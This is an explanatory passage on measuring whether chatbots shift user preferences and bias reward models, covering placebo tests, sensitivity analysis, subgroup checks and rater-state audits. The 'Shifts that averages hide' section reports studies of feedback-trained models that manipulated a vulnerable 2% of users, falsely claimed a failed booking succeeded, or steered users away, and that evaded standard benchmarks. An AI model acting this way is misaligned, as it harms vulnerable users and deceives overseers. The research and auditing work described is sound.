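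The comparison topic is hard to choose. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that the comparison must share the hidden causes of the outcome being studied but have no causal link to the exposure. Preferences about photographs probably have no causal link to the exposure, but they may not share the hidden causes, because a hidden liking for easily scanned text needn't affect which photograph someone chooses. Preferences about the layout of a printed timetable are more likely to share that cause, but the chatbot's formatting could have changed those preferences.

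A company with old records can do better by testing choices that people made before they first used a chatbot. If, after the same adjustments, future heavy users already chose bullet points three percentage points more often than future light users, their later exposure can't explain that gap. According to *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), placebo tests can be more powerful and more credible when researchers have data from several earlier periods.

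*Negative controls* warns that biases in opposite directions can cancel out, so a biased method can still pass a placebo test. A method may also fail because of errors in the placebo comparison itself, so a failure doesn't prove that a hidden cause distorted the main result.

### Hidden causes

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose the company doesn't know who reads on a small screen. If 60% of heavy users and 30% of light users do, and small screens make users 10 percentage points more likely to choose bullet points, then screen size accounts for (0.6 − 0.3) × 10 = 3 of the seven points. To account for all seven, small screens would have to raise that likelihood by about 23 points, which seems unlikely. The company might therefore call its estimate robust, even though the true effect of exposure was only four points.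 Its correction would then remove three points of preference that didn't come from the chatbot.

In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) describe a real case of this kind. Microsoft switched on a Windows feature for a random group of users and let others opt in. People who opted in used their computers more, so comparing them with people who didn't is similar to comparing heavy and light chatbot users.

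In the random group, the feature reduced the probability of its target outcome by 43%, but the best methods estimated a 54% reduction from the opt-in data. That estimate easily passed the usual sensitivity test, because a hidden cause could have reduced it to zero only by explaining about 75% of the remaining variation in both feature use and the outcome. An estimate for another outcome agreed with the experiment but looked fragile, because a hidden cause explaining only 1.3% of the corresponding variation could have reduced it to zero.

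A correction depends on the size of an effect, but the usual test only compares the estimate with zero, so large effects tend to pass even if their size is wrong. Young and Dillon recommend also testing against other values and checking how well the recorded data predict the outcome. For the 54% estimate, the recorded data predicted the outcome barely better than chance among people who had the feature.

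### Shifts that averages hide

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drugs or violence. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while continuing to give appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

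The researchers used other language models as judges to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a task where the assistant's booking tool failed, the model trained without filtering learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, while the model trained with filtering learned to talk users out of booking.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. The experiments don't measure how common such users are in reality, but they show that a population average can miss them.

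Suppose the probability of approving harmful advice rises from 25% to 75% among 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else. The average rises by only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or one percentage point. Detecting a change that small can take tens of thousands of people in each group. If the company could identify the vulnerable users, about 20 of them in each group would be enough to detect the 50-point change. A random sample of 1,000 users per group would include about 20 vulnerable users in each.

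Checks must therefore look at subgroups. If the company doesn't know which users are vulnerable, it can ask each person several questions before and after exposure and look for a few people whose answers have changed a lot. Simulated users may be a poor guide to which groups to examine, since *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites evidence that tests with simulators obscure differences between demographic groups.

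*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were more common in personal areas such as relationships. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, so a company that tracked only approval would count them as successes.

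The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues note that the kinds of people who gave feedback may also have changed. These data therefore don't show that earlier models created the preference.

Experiments can measure effects on users more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends tests released with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. Its experiments in the US, the UK and India measured whether models used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behavior changed. Measuring both matters because a model can use a tactic that fails, or influence people in a way that a list of known tactics doesn't cover.

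### Raters whose state changes

Paid raters' judgments could shift too, for instance after weeks of reading distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for this. If p₀ is the probability that raters would normally choose an answer, f is the share of labels they give in an altered state, and δ is how much that state changes the probability, the observed share is

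p̄ = p₀ + fδ

For example, if 20% of labels come from strained raters, who are 15 points more likely to choose an emotionally validating answer, the share of all labels favoring that answer rises by three points. A rise from 50% to 53% creates a score gap of ln(53/47), or 0.12. If the starting model gives validating answers half the time, the exact optimum of penalized training with β = 0.1 would be a model that gives them 77% of the time.

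Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, and if their judgments are correlated, the effective number of labels grows more slowly than the number of raters. Testing the reward model on held-out labels doesn't reveal the shift, because those labels come from raters with the same shift.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore suggest examining the trained models. Their audit uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety questions. It measures, for example, how soon an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation it gives relative to practical advice. They predict that strained raters would make models more validating mainly on prompts about distress, whereas general training for warmth would do so about equally on every topic.

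The planned pilot would use three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for one stage of Tulu's training, so the pilot could also detect an emotional style passing from one model to another. But it could not show that raters' working conditions had caused that style. Showing that would require records of the raters or a controlled experiment.

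A company with such records could test whether raters choose validating answers more often as they read more distressing material.

### Warning signs

- The corrected reward model predicts heavily exposed users' choices better than the uncorrected one. It may be fitting their acquired tastes more closely instead of removing them.
- Two choice models predict equally well but give very different counterfactual preferences. The estimate depends on an assumption that the data can't test.
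- The method finds an effect of exposure on choices people made before they first used a chatbot. Heavy and light users already differed.
- The recorded data barely predict what people choose. Hidden causes may have distorted the size of the estimated shift, even if it passes a sensitivity test.
- The successor uses fewer bullet points but sounds more confident or makes more factual errors. The correction has moved the bias or removed something useful.
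- Average preferences hardly move, but a few users change sharply. The model may be influencing a vulnerable minority.
- Raters' choices drift as their workload grows, even on comparable prompts. The labels may reflect the raters' state as well as the quality of the answers.
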